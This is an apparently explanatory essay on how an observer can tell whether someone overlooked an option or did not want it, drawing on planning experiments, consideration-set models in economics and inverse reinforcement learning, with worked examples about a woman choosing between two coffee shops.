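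In their alternative, the planner starts with almost nothing in mind and imagines moving towards the goal. After each imagined step, she looks at the part of the scene just ahead. If something is in the way, she adds it to her construal and continues from there. She forgets things she has not needed for a while. Her final construal is a by-product of imagining a route, and she never compares it with others.

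Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine of the earlier experiments. In one that tested recall, their model and value-guided construal did about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Their model did much better in the two experiments with hidden obstacles, at 0.88 against 0.65 and 0.95 against 0.74. Those experiments may favour it, because participants could only discover obstacles one at a time, which is also how the model works. But the model also offers a solution to the paradox and does at least as well on recall, so it is the more believable account of how planners think.

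The two theories differ on when Alice will consider the door. If she follows the formula, she will include it in her plan as long as it leads to something good enough. If she builds up her construal as she goes, she will include it only when her imagined walk comes near it. She imagines going down the main street, nothing stops her, and she has no reason to look towards the courtyard, however much she loves the bakery, so an observer can't infer from her oversight that she had little to gain. This extends the theory beyond its evidence, since Chen and colleagues tested which obstacles people think of, not which openings they miss.

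### Attention spills over

In value-guided construal, an obstacle's position matters only because it affects which routes are good. But people find it hard to attend to one thing and ignore what is right beside it. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues looked for signs of this difficulty in the awareness ratings from Ho and colleagues' first two experiments. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which 35 people had six seconds to plan a route while keeping their eyes on the centre of the maze.

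If participants were aware of an obstacle, they tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of the obstacles furthest from it. This remained true after the researchers accounted for how useful each obstacle was to the plan. As a result, people often included a useless obstacle in their construals when it was beside a useful one, and were more likely to leave out a useful obstacle when it was surrounded by useless ones. They came closer to the ideal when most of the useful obstacles were on the same side, left or right. They also solved those mazes faster and strayed less from the best route.

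da Silva Castanheira and colleagues then changed the theory to include a "spotlight" of attention. They took the importance that value-guided construal gives to each obstacle and averaged it with that of any neighbours within three squares. The new version predicted awareness better in all three sets of data. In the laboratory experiment, though, the improvement came entirely from mazes with useful obstacles on both sides, and the original theory did better when they were mainly on one side.

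People also differed a good deal. Some kept attending mainly to one side of the maze, even when the useful obstacles were on both sides. Fitting the spotlight's width to each person predicted the laboratory ratings even better, although each person did few trials and the researchers could not fit a width for seven of the 35 people.

In the original account, people ignore what they can do without. If attention works like a spotlight, they will sometimes also miss something that would have helped them, because of where it is. This is of some use to an observer, who can often see that a passage is hard to spot among other things, even without knowing how useful it would be to the person walking by.

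The new version still begins with the ideal construal and then blurs it, so it does not solve the paradox. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that attention might first narrow the scene, and that people might then build a construal step by step, as Chen and colleagues propose. They also report that participants solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the ideal, which neither version of value-guided construal explains. Nearly everyone did well on these mazes, so the experiment offers little evidence on whether a better construal leads to a better route.

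### When a notch becomes a shortcut

These experiments are about obstacles, which people can safely ignore when they are not in the way. Alice, however, overlooks an opening, and so she misses out on a better coffee every morning. Explaining her mistake requires a theory of why people leave out something worth keeping in mind.

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, propose that people avoid two kinds of mental effort. One is keeping details in mind, as before, and the other is changing from one construal to another. They tested this in two online studies with 377 and 294 adults.

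Participants had to find their way past notched blocks in a series of mazes. In the first mazes the notches were useless, so treating each block as solid made sense. In later mazes some notches were shortcuts, but people who were used to ignoring notches tended to keep ignoring them and take the long way round. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths compared the participants with computer programs that simplified the mazes and tended to keep their earlier simplifications. These programs explained when participants took the best route or a worse one, and how long they took to respond.

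Psychologists usually use simpler tasks to measure how much switching impairs performance. *Systematic research is needed on the potential effects of lifelong technology experience* describes how they compare people's speed or accuracy on one task with their performance when alternating between two. Ho, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, likens the effort of switching tasks to that of switching languages.

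In the earlier example, suppose Alice has walked past solid buildings all week, and that starting to see this one as a building with a notch carries a penalty of 4 units. The route through the notch is now worth −14 to her, against −13 for the usual way round, so she goes round. She would use the notch only if it saved her more than five steps. A newcomer with no settled way of seeing the building would go through it. The two want the same thing and are looking at the same building, but they take different routes because of the buildings Alice has walked past.

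Ho gives an everyday example that is very close to Alice's situation. A person crossing a city can think of a building as one large obstacle or as a network of rooms and hallways that she might be able to walk through. People hardly ever go through a stranger's living room to get to work, so treating a building as an obstacle usually serves them well. It fails in the rare case where the building is open and there is something good on the other side.

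The notch results may have another explanation. After several mazes in which the notches were useless, a participant might reasonably expect the next ones to be useless too, and not check. Her expectation would be out of date, but changing it might take no extra effort. Response times help to separate the two explanations, because someone who switches should need extra time to do it. But the two may well combine, since a person who expects a notch to be useless has little reason to make the effort to switch.

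### The candle and the box of tacks

Psychologists have known about a similar rigidity, called functional fixedness, since the 1940s. Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people never thought of this, and tried to tack the candle to the wall or melt it on. They accepted the answer at once when they learned it. They already knew that a box can be tacked to a wall, but while solving the problem they thought of this one only as a container for the tacks.

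Experimenters hand some people the tacks in the box and others the same box empty. People do better when the box is empty, which shows that its use as a container causes the difficulty. *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* used a similar task and found that six- and seven-year-olds were slower to use a box as a support if they had just seen it hold something. Five-year-olds were not slower, and they did better than the older children when the box had held something. The difficulty seems to arise only after children have learned what a box is for.

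In *Functional fixedness in tool use*, Munoz Rubke and colleagues (2018) taught people what some tools were for by different methods, such as a written description, a video or hands-on practice, and then gave them mechanical puzzles. Misleading knowledge about the tools got people stuck on simple puzzles but had no effect on harder ones. People with a good grasp of everyday physics and good motor skills were less likely to get stuck this way, while creativity made no difference. Functional fixedness therefore doesn't explain every missed solution, and is most plausible as an explanation when the familiar approach looks as if it should work.

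A familiar approach that works can also hide a better one. *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, in Scientific American, describes how researchers gave chess players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate and a shorter, much less familiar one. Most players did not find the shorter one, although they insisted that they were looking for it, and nothing in their reports explained why they missed it. If people can miss an option even while searching for it, Alice, who is not searching for anything, could easily miss the door.

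Alice also has no need to search, because her usual route still gets her a coffee. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* distinguishes such cases from those in which a known strategy stops working. People are good at changing strategies when they have to. When the old strategy still works, looking for another takes time and may turn up nothing, and even a better one may not be worth the effort of learning. If the main street were closed one morning, Alice might well discover the unlocked building that day.

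### Options that no map shows

An observer can point to a notch on a map, but in many decisions the options aren't in view and the person has to recall them from memory. Someone deciding what to cook for dinner could make thousands of dishes but thinks of only a few.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, distinguish two ways of valuing an action to explain how a few options come to mind. A cached value is a rough average of how well the action has worked out in the past, such as "steak is good". It is quick to retrieve but does not change with the situation. A context-specific value takes the present situation into account, for instance that tonight's guest is a vegetarian. Morris and colleagues propose that people use cached values to come up with a few candidates, and then context-specific values to choose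 among them.

They first showed by simulation why this could be a good arrangement. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions, and a person has 1,025 units of time. Performing an action takes 25 units, and thinking one through takes 1. If she thinks through all of them, she has time to make only one choice, a perfect one. If she always acts on habit, she can make 41 choices, many of them poor. If she considers five candidates each time, she can make 34 choices, and they are considerably better than the habitual ones. The best number of candidates in the simulation was between 2 and 12, unless past value was a perfect guide to present value.

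Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments, with 3,972 participants in total, to find out whether people do this. In the first, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Afterwards they listed everything that had come to mind, including dishes they had rejected immediately, and rated how much they liked each dish in general and how good it would be that night. Morris and colleagues chose this unusual situation to separate the two values. Relying on cached values usually works because the two mostly go together in ordinary life.

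Among 185 people, 66% of the dishes that came to mind were above the middle of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it. For suitability that night, 49% were above the middle and 33% below. General liking predicted what people thought of about three times as strongly as suitability did (0.47 against 0.16 in standardised units). Participants reported their thoughts from memory and may have forgotten some dishes they dismissed quickly, but forgetting alone would not easily explain why they listed so many unsuitable favourites. Morris and colleagues conclude from the nine experiments that people then chose among the options they had thought of mainly by what suited the situation.

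What someone fails to think of is therefore only loosely related to what she likes. If a woman recovering from surgery does not consider mashed potatoes, an observer has some reason to suspect that they are not a favourite of hers, but much less reason to think that she would turn them down that evening if he suggested them. Past success also affects what comes to mind. If Alice tried the courtyard a few times when every building was locked, she may have stopped thinking of going to the bakery, even though she likes its coffee as much as ever.

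## How can not noticing an option be told apart from not wanting it?

A single walk to the fast-food place can't show whether Alice dislikes the bakery or has not thought of the way in. An observer can learn more if he treats her preference and her construal as two unknowns and looks at several of her choices together. Rane and colleagues write this joint inference as

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | path) ∝ *P*(path | *R*, *T̃*) · *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

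*R* is what Alice wants, and *T̃* is the town as she construes it. The observer now needs a prior for each combination of the two, and he applies the soft choice rule to the town she has in mind instead of the real one. He then finds the probability of a preference by adding up the posteriors of all the combinations that include it.

In reward-only inference, he replaces *T̃* with the real town, *T*:

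*P*(*R* | path) ∝ *P*(path | *R*, *T*) · *P*(*R*)

This is the same calculation, except that the observer assigns a prior probability of zero to every construal but the correct one. Nothing Alice does can raise those probabilities above zero, so the observer can attribute her behavior only to her preferences or to random mistakes.

### Three mazes

Rane and colleagues compared the two kinds of inference in mazes where a pink goal stands for the bakery and a yellow goal for the fast-food place. A simplified example with round numbers shows how their conclusions can differ. Alice walks through three mazes. In the first, she can reach both goals without using a notch, and she goes to pink. In the other two, she can reach pink only through a notch, and she goes to yellow.

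The observer considers four hypotheses and gives each a prior of 25%. Alice prefers either pink or yellow, and she either notices notches or assumes every block is solid. When both goals seem reachable to her, she picks the one she prefers with 90% probability. When only one seems reachable, she picks that one.

| Alice ... | Pink in the open maze | Yellow in one notched maze | Yellow in the other | Likelihood | Posterior |
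|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers pink, notices notches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| prefers pink, does not notice | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.07 |
| prefers yellow, does not notice | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.09, and the two hypotheses in which she prefers pink account for 0.909 of that. Joint inference gives a probability of about 0.83 that she prefers pink, although she went there on only one of three walks. Reward-only inference keeps just the two rows in which she notices notches, with likelihoods of 0.009 if she prefers pink and 0.081 if she doesn't, so it gives pink a probability of 0.10. In Rane and colleagues' version of this case, the computer models also gave different answers about which goal she preferred, and most human observers agreed with joint inference.

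Both observers saw the same three walks. The reward-only observer has to treat either the one walk to pink or the two walks to yellow as slips, and one slip is more likely than two. The joint observer can explain all three walks without any slips.

Nearly all of his evidence about her taste comes from the open maze. If he had seen only the two walks to yellow, joint inference would give pink a probability of 0.36. If she did not notice the notches, those walks are equally likely whichever colour she prefers, so they favour yellow only because she may have noticed them.

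More walks of the same kind do not fix this. After ten walks to yellow in notched mazes, and none in an open one, joint inference gives a probability of 0.43 that Alice prefers pink, and this climbs towards 0.50 with further walks. Someone who knew about the notches would have ended up at pink now and then by mistake, so the observer becomes sure that Alice does not notice the notches, and his estimate of her taste returns to its starting value. Reward-only inference instead favours yellow by about 3.5 billion to 1 after the same ten walks.

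### How much depends on the prior

The result of 0.83 also depends on the assumption that Alice had a 50% chance of noticing the notches. If the observer instead assumes that 80% of people notice them, the probability of pink falls to 0.69. At 95% it falls to 0.40, and at 99% to 0.18. Yellow becomes more likely than pink at about 92%. Two observers who agree on everything Alice did and use the same equation correctly can therefore disagree about what she wants, because one thinks the notches are obvious and the other thinks they are easy to miss.

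An observer can often set a reasonable prior on whether someone noticed a passage by looking at the passage itself. Nearly everyone would notice a glass door with customers streaming through it, but few would try the back door of an office block. The observer also has to avoid assuming that the person can see what he sees, since he may be looking at a map with the notches marked.

The equation uses a single joint prior for both unknowns, *P*(*R*, *T̃*), because people may be more likely to notice the way to something they want, as value-guided construal predicts. If nine in ten people who prefer pink notice the notches, but only one in ten of those who prefer yellow do, then pink and yellow are equally likely after the same three walks. Alice's failure to use the notches is now evidence against her preferring pink, and it cancels out the evidence from her visit to pink in the open maze. On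 Chen and colleagues' account, noticing depends much less on taste, so the probability that she prefers pink stays closer to 0.83.

### Evidence that separates the two

To learn what Alice wants, the observer should look for choices in which she almost certainly noticed both options. If she goes to pink in a second open maze, the probability that she prefers pink rises from 0.83 to 0.98. In ordinary life, he might wait for a day when a van sells the bakery's coffee outside the fast-food place.

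He can also make the option obvious by telling her about it. Suppose he has seen only the two walks to yellow, so pink has a probability of 0.36. He explains the notches to Alice and watches her walk through another notched maze. If she goes to pink, its probability rises to 0.83, the same as if the maze were open, because she now knows about the notches. If she goes to yellow again, pink's probability falls to 0.06. So if she changes her behaviour after being told, that is good evidence that she had not noticed the option, and if she carries on as before, that is good evidence that she did not want it. The inference is weaker if how he tells her also gives her a new reason to go. For example, she may visit the bakery once out of curiosity, or because he praised its coffee.

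A detour can show what she noticed without showing anything about her taste in coffee. In the tram stop example, the route round the building took 12 steps and the passage through it took 8. If each step costs one unit and *β* is 1, someone who has noticed the passage goes round less than 2% of the time, while someone who thinks there is no way through the building always goes round. One detour is therefore about 55 times as likely if she hasn't noticed the passage as if she has, whichever coffee she prefers. An observer who was 95% sure that she notices such passages should now be only about 25% sure. If he then uses that 25% for the three mazes, the probability that she prefers pink rises from 0.40 to 0.88.

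This works only if Alice had no other reason for going round. She may enjoy the longer walk, or feel awkward about cutting through an office. The observer also has to assume that someone who misses one passage tends to miss others. That is more plausible for notches that look alike than for a passage by the tram stop and a courtyard across town.

Searching is also informative. If Alice tries the door handles of the buildings around the courtyard, she evidently wants something inside and does not know whether she can get in. The student who walked round a building to look for a food truck likewise showed that he wanted its food and did not know whether it was there. Not searching is much weaker evidence, because people rarely look for alternatives when their usual way works.

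### Taking an option away

Economists usually have records of what people bought but not of how they came to choose it. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that economists can still infer from such records what a person noticed, if the available options change over time. They assume that a person picks her favourite from the options she pays attention to, which they call her consideration set, a term from marketing research.

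Suppose a canteen serves soup, pasta and salad, and Alice takes the soup. Another day the pasta has sold out, and she takes the salad, even though there is still soup. If she had never noticed the pasta, its absence should not have changed her choice. She must therefore have noticed it when she took the soup, so she prefers soup to pasta. Masatlioglu and colleagues call the conclusion that she noticed the pasta "revealed attention".

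The argument needs one assumption about attention. If *S* is the set of options on offer and Γ(*S*) the set she considers, then

Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* without *x*) whenever *x* is not in Γ(*S*)

The assumption is that removing an option a person has overlooked does not change which options she considers. It holds for someone who is unaware of an option and unaware that she is missing anything. It also holds for someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers, or who goes to the bicycle shop with the largest range and considers only what it sells.

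Alice's canteen choices can also leave part of her ranking unknown. Suppose she takes the soup when only soup and pasta are on offer, and the pasta when only pasta and salad are on offer. She may like salad best but overlook it whenever there is pasta, or she may like it least and have overlooked the soup on the day she took the salad. Both accounts fit all four choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept a preference as revealed only if it holds in every account that fits the choices. Alice's preference for soup over pasta meets this test, but these choices don't determine where she ranks salad.

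The method can correct a conclusion that looks safe. In one example, a supermarket has two aisles with room for two products each, and a customer visits only the first. She likes *t* best, then *x*, then *z*, then *y*. The shop always puts *y* and *z* in the first aisle when it has them. It never puts *x* beside *y*, because both come in big boxes, and *t* gets only leftover space. The customer therefore never buys *x* while *y* is in stock. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed judging people's welfare directly from their choices, without a theory of how they make them. By that criterion, *y* is better for her than *x*, although she likes *x* more.

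Now *y* sells out. The shop moves *x* into the first aisle, and she switches from *z* to *x*. Her switch shows that she had noticed *y* and liked *z* better. Then *z* sells out too, *t* moves up, and she switches from *x* to *t*, which shows that she likes *x* better than *z*. Together, the two switches show that she likes *x* better than *y*, which matches her true taste. The observer can therefore conclude, from her purchases alone, that she overlooks *x* on the days when only *x* and *y* are in stock and she buys *y*. Bernheim and Rangel would not necessarily object, since in earlier work they accepted that a judgment of welfare should allow for a person who is mistaken about which options she has.

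### Where the method fails

The assumption about attention can be wrong. An overlooked product on a crowded shelf can hide others, so people may notice more when there is less to look at. Masatlioglu and colleagues discuss work by Lleras and others on attention of this kind. Suppose a shopper likes apricot jam best, then plum, then raspberry. On the full shelf, she notices only the raspberry and buys it. When the plum sells out, the gap makes the apricot easier to see, and she buys that. An observer who uses the method wrongly concludes that she had noticed the plum and that she likes raspberry better than plum.

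The assumption also fails if people infer something about the other options when one is missing. Someone who finds one brand of baby food gone from the shelf may suspect a recall and start reading the labels of brands she had never looked at.

Some patterns of choice would show that the model is wrong. If one change in a person's choices reveals that she prefers *z* to *t*, another that she prefers *t* to *y*, and a third that she prefers *y* to *z*, no fixed preference of the kind the model requires can fit. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices fit their model exactly when the revealed preferences never form such a cycle. Choices that pass this test, as the jam buyer's two purchases do, don't prove that the model is right.

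The bigger problem for Alice's observer is that the method only works when people choose inconsistently. If removing an option she did not take never changes what Alice does, she may have considered every option and chosen her favourite each time, or she may have considered only the one she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest using other data in such cases, such as eye-tracking or records of which pages an online shopper visited. They also show that choices would reveal the full order of preference if people always considered at least two options. But if there are only two places to get coffee, assuming that Alice always considers two means assuming that she thought of the bakery.

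### Options that come to mind only sometimes

Alice might also think of the door on some mornings and not on others. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who notices each option with a fixed probability and then takes the best of those she has noticed. If she notices nothing, she goes without. In a working paper with the same title, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) write the probability that she chooses *a* from a set *A* as

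*p*(*a*, *A*) = *γ*(*a*) · Π (1 − *γ*(*b*))

where *γ*(*a*) is the probability that she notices *a*, and the product runs over all the options *b* in *A* that she likes better. To choose *a*, she has to notice it and miss everything she would rather have.

Suppose Alice prefers the bakery but thinks of it on only 30% of mornings, while she thinks of the fast-food place on 90%. She goes to the bakery 30% of the time and to the fast-food place 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), and on the remaining 7% of mornings she has no coffee. An observer who equates frequency with preference would conclude that she likes fast food twice as much. But Beth, who prefers fast food, would have the same habits if she thought of it on 63% of mornings and of the bakery on 81%. Their habits would differ only if one of the places closed.

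| | Both open | Fast-food place closed | Bakery closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, who prefers the bakery | Bakery 30%, fast food 63% | Bakery 30% | Fast food 90% |
| Beth, who prefers fast food | Bakery 30%, fast food 63% | Bakery 81% | Fast food 63% |

If Alice thinks of the bakery, she goes there, so closing the fast-food place doesn't change how often she visits the bakery. She goes to the fast-food place only when she hasn't thought of the bakery, so she goes there more often once the bakery has closed. In this model, the preferred option is always the one whose closure changes how often she visits the other. The soft choice rule cannot produce this pattern, because under that rule closing either place makes her more likely to go to the other.

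Closures reveal her preference, and the mornings without coffee reveal what she notices. Suppose there is also a tea room, which Alice thinks of on half of her mornings. With only the bakery and the fast-food place open, she goes without a drink 7% of the time. With the bakery and the tea room open it is 35%, and with the fast-food place and the tea room open it is 5%. Manzini and Mariotti show that the probability of noticing the bakery is

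1 − √(0.07 × 0.35 / 0.05) = 0.3

With enough data of this kind, the observer can work out both the order of the chooser's preferences and how often she notices each option, without knowing anything about her tastes beforehand. Only one answer fits the data, whereas Masatlioglu and colleagues' method usually leaves several possible answers.

Manzini and Mariotti achieve this with a stronger assumption, that the chance of noticing an option doesn't depend on what else is on offer, and that noticing one option doesn't make a person more or less likely to notice another. They cite estimates from a study of product brands that support this independence. But in the maze experiments, people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its neighbours too. Manzini and Mariotti also prove that if attention could vary freely with the options on offer, their model would fit any data and so explain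 nothing.

The probability of noticing must also lie strictly between 0 and 1. The observer has plenty to compare if she thinks of the door on three mornings in ten, but if she never thinks of it, she behaves exactly as if the bakery did not exist. He then can't learn from her ordinary mornings what she would do if she knew, so he has to tell her about the door or find her in a situation where she can't miss the bakery.

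### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Every method so far assumes something about how people get from what they want to what they do. Such an assumption is unavoidable, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any set of wants and any behaviour, some planner leads from one to the other.

Masatlioglu and colleagues note that a person's choices reveal nothing about her preferences unless we assume something about which options she notices. Without such an assumption, anyone can claim that she picked an option because she ignored all the others, so any choice is consistent with any preference.

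The three mazes show why more data does not help. Suppose the observer also allows for a perverse Alice, who picks the goal she likes less with probability 0.9. A perverse Alice who prefers yellow behaves exactly like a normal Alice who prefers pink. If the observer starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to prefer pink or yellow, nothing she does will change his probability that she is perverse, however long he watches. If that probability is 1%, the probability that she prefers pink is still 0.83. If it is 50%, the probability that she prefers pink stays at 0.50.

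This problem is more serious than some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour that fits a reward function also fits the same function with every number doubled, but this does no harm because the order of preferences is unchanged. If an observer has seen someone in too few situations, he can watch her in more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work in which combining several environments reduced this kind of ambiguity. Those results assume that the observer already knows how the person plans.

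Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Besides the perverse planner, this measure favours two empty accounts of Alice, one in which she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does, and another in which her only wish is to do exactly what she does. Both take hardly more code than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account would be longer, because it would also have to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, people offer more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to specify why this seems to affect them more when they are buying chocolate than when they are buying wine.

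These ambiguities matter to anyone who acts on another person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which measures a plan by how far its outcome falls short of the best achievable. Whatever plan the helper chooses, some set of wants that fits the person's behaviour would make that shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible plan's.

### Replies to the theorem

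A sceptic can object that the argument about simplicity would also count against simple explanations in physics. Physicists explain events by natural laws and a starting state of the universe. Someone could instead propose an empty universe with one law that lists everything that will ever happen, but this would not make physicists give up on simple explanations. Similarly, a sensible account of a person could be long and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, since her behaviour is complicated too. This is a fair objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's claim about the length of sensible accounts, which they call a conjecture. It does not help rule out the perverse Alice, whose account is about as simple as the normal one.

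Armstrong and Mindermann favour accepting some assumptions and trying to keep them modest. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable way to act. In the three mazes, the observer has to assume that Alice usually picks the goal she prefers when both seem reachable, and to estimate how likely she is to notice a notch. People do not always share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

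Even with the right model of someone's irrationality, we cannot always infer what she wants from what she does. People often discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward gains extra appeal when it is close. Someone can plan to eat at the vegetarian café and then give in when she passes the doughnut shop. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse this and similar kinds of discounting in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They find that such a person's behaviour generally does not contain enough information about her rewards to work out the best policy for her.

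An observer may still be able to narrow down the possibilities. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the reverse case, in which the observer knows what an AI system is trying to achieve but not what it believes. They assume that the system makes the choices it believes are best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the situations where it was trained. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the system has done so far but would lead it to choose different treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Its past behaviour rules out part of the scale,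 but not enough for the observer to predict its choice. With other data, the same calculation sometimes rules out a decision.

Imperfect assumptions can still be useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors about rewards, but the errors shrank as the model improved. So Alice's observer would probably do better to estimate roughly how many people miss the door than to assume that everyone knows about it.

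He could also ask Alice whether she knew that the building was open. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values shift with matters as trivial as the order of the questions, but a question about what she knew is much easier to answer than one about what she values. If she says she didn't know, he has no reason left to treat her walks past the building as evidence that she doesn't want to go to the bakery.

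## How well do adults infer what another person noticed?

An observer who can't ask Alice what she knew has to infer it from the routes she takes. Joint inference does this with Bayes' rule. Rane and colleagues tested whether people, who don't explicitly calculate likelihoods, reach the same conclusions. They simulated four people, each walking through the same three mazes. Two could walk through notches, and two treated every block as solid. In each pair, one preferred the pink goal and the other preferred the yellow one. The researchers gave these twelve routes to the joint model, the reward-only model and 100 human participants.

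The participants watched a replay of each route, then answered two true-or-false questions about each simulated person: whether she had realised that she could walk through notches, and whether she preferred pink to yellow. Unlike the questions in the food-truck experiment, these had correct answers, because the researchers had set each person's preference and construal.

| The simulated person ... | Joint model's answer | Reward-only model's answer | Participants who got her preference right |
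|---|---|---|---|
| notices notches, prefers pink | Pink | Pink | 99% |
| does not notice, prefers pink | Pink | Yellow | 70% |
| notices notches, prefers yellow | Yellow | Yellow | 98% |
| does not notice, prefers yellow | Yellow | Yellow | 98% |

The 70% figure is for the person in Alice's position, who goes to pink in the open maze and to yellow in the other two. The reward-only model assigned a high probability to her preferring yellow. It was right about the person in the bottom row only by luck, because it assumed that she knew the way to pink in every maze and chose not to go there.

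If the participants had been guessing, the chance of 70 or more being right about Alice's counterpart would have been about 4 in 100,000. Given the sample size, the true share of people who get this right is probably between 60% and 78%. So most people can get it right despite the two visits to yellow, but a substantial minority can't.

### How much the instructions gave away

The participants had a lot of help. The instructions warned them that notches can be hard to see and that the people in the mazes might not be paying attention to them. The instructions also said that each person would always pick her preferred colour if she thought she could get to it, and that a goal might seem out of reach to someone who ignored the notches. Participants then practised on an example. After each set of routes, they answered two questions, one of which was explicitly about whether the person had realised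 that notches were passable.

With these rules, the hard case can be solved without probabilities. In the open maze she can see a way to both goals and goes to pink, so she prefers pink. She would therefore go to pink whenever she thought she could, so the two times she went to yellow, she must have thought she couldn't get to pink. Thirty people still answered that she did not prefer pink, which is also the answer they would have reached by counting her visits.

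Rane and colleagues report that people's judgments about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and at 0.757 with the reward-only model. Each correlation rests on only four points, one for each simulated person. They coded "prefers pink" as 1 and "prefers yellow" as −1. On this scale, the participants' average answers were 0.98, 0.40, −0.96 and −0.96, in the order of the table. Completely certain predictions of 1, 1, −1 and −1 correlate at 0.970 with these averages, and predictions of 1, −1, −1 and −1 correlate at 0.757. The published correlations therefore add no information to the table, and the difference between them comes entirely from the second simulated person.

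A high correlation also doesn't show that people understood her. If only half of the participants had said that she preferred pink, as expected from random guessing, the joint model's correlation would still be 0.90 and the reward-only model's 0.87.

The 70% is the useful result, but it comes from people who had just been told that others overlook notches. Alice's observer gets no such warning. Rane and colleagues also point out that they knew in advance which feature of the maze a person might miss, while a real street has countless features that someone might or might not have in mind.

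### Knowledge, and the trouble of acquiring it

People can also judge what someone knows from whether they look something up. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 adults an explorer who could collect a map before searching an island for treasure. Participants judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much he thought the map would tell him.

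Whether people look something up is an imperfect sign of what they know, because they often do without information that is too much trouble to get and often check what they already know when checking is easy. Suppose treasure is buried in one of four places, and each takes an hour to dig. An explorer with no idea where to start will dig for two and a half hours on average, but a reliable map would cut that to one hour, saving him an hour and a half. If fetching the map takes three hours, he will leave it whether or not he knows where the treasure is, so an observer can't tell whether he knows. If fetching it takes only half an hour and he still leaves it, he probably knows where to dig or doubts that the map is reliable. If the map is lying at his feet, he may pick it up even if he already knows where to dig.

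Aboody and Jara-Ettinger modeled an observer who expects the explorer to weigh information against its cost in this way. The model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.86 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.93).

This kind of reasoning could help or mislead Alice's observer. Suppose she passes a noticeboard with a plan of the courtyard every morning and never looks at it. He might conclude that she already knows the way to the bakery and does not care to take it. But she might also be ignoring the plan because it has not occurred to her that there is anything to find out. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger's participants had a reason to consider this, because they were asked how much the explorer expected to learn from the map. The study does not show whether an observer would think of it without being prompted.

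### What comes to mind, and what does not

Sometimes a person says aloud which options she is considering. Morris and colleagues found that people mostly think of options that have been good in the past, even if those options do not suit the occasion. *Inverse option generation* describes four studies of whether ordinary people know this and use it to infer what others value.

In the paper's example, a friend is deciding what to cook for a vegetarian couple. She wonders aloud about pizza, burritos or penne alfredo, then settles on a stir-fry. Pizza and burritos may have come to mind because they are common. Penne alfredo is less common, so she most likely thought of it because she loves it. Participants made inferences of this kind, using the options a person had rejected to learn more about her tastes than they could have learned from her final choice.

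An example with invented numbers shows why the uncommon dish is more informative. Suppose 80% of people who love pizza would think of it when planning this dinner, and so would 70% of everyone else. Hearing the friend mention pizza then multiplies the odds that she loves it by only 1.14. If penne alfredo would come to mind for 30% of the people who love it and 3% of everyone else, hearing her mention it multiplies the odds that she loves it by 10.

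By the same numbers, if she does not mention penne alfredo, the odds that she loves it fall by only about a quarter, because most people who love it would not have thought of it either. Few people would think of a bakery inside a closed courtyard, so an observer should conclude very little about Alice's taste from her not thinking of it. But the four studies are about options that do come to mind, and people who draw sensible conclusions from those may still conclude too much when someone doesn't mention an option.

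### How long she hesitates

People also infer preferences from how long someone takes to decide. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a friend who immediately chooses a movie over a hike, but takes a long time to choose a movie over a museum. Most of us would guess that she prefers the museum to the hike, even though she never chose between them.

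To explain this guess, Gates and colleagues use a standard model of how people decide between two things, called the drift diffusion model. The chooser collects noisy impressions in favour of one option or the other, and her running total moves up and down. When it reaches an upper limit, *θ*, she takes option *a*, and when it reaches the lower limit, −*θ*, she takes *b*. On average the total moves at the rate

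*μ* = *k* · (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))

where *u* is how much she values each option and *k* is how sensitive she is to the difference. Without the noise, she would need half as long to decide if the difference were twice as large. The observer uses Bayes' rule to go backwards from the choice and the time it took to the values. A quick choice then suggests a strong preference, and a slow one suggests that she found the options about equally good.

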